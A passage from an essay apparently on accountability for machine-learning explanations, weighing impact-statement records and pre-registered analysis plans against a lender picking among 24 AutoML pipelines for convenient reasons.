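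This argument assumes that the records exist and are complete, and the lawsuit is hypothetical, so it provides no evidence that documentation works in practice. The little evidence about current records isn't encouraging. Sharma and colleagues note that quantitative researchers often report data preparation poorly, even though it can significantly affect their results. The logging tool mentioned at the start, which filed preprocessing steps under the model's parameters, had a similar weakness. Neither example is about impact statements, and a legal duty might improve record-keeping. But a complete statement helps only if someone reads it, and a regulator with hundreds of long documents may not examine many of them closely.

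Developers can also write down their plans in advance. Scientists pre-register a study by publishing their analysis plan before they see the data, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report the most convenient one. Sharma and colleagues think this could help with explanations if the plan covers every model and setting an AutoML program might try, but they haven't tested it.

A pre-registered plan would stop a lender from choosing among 24 pipelines after seeing which reasons each one produces, but the lender could still plan to use a bad method, such as replacing every blank with a 1. Following a plan too strictly could also do harm. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma problem only after training their models, and they were right to change course. A sensible rule would let developers depart from the plan if they record the original version, the change and the reason for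 it.
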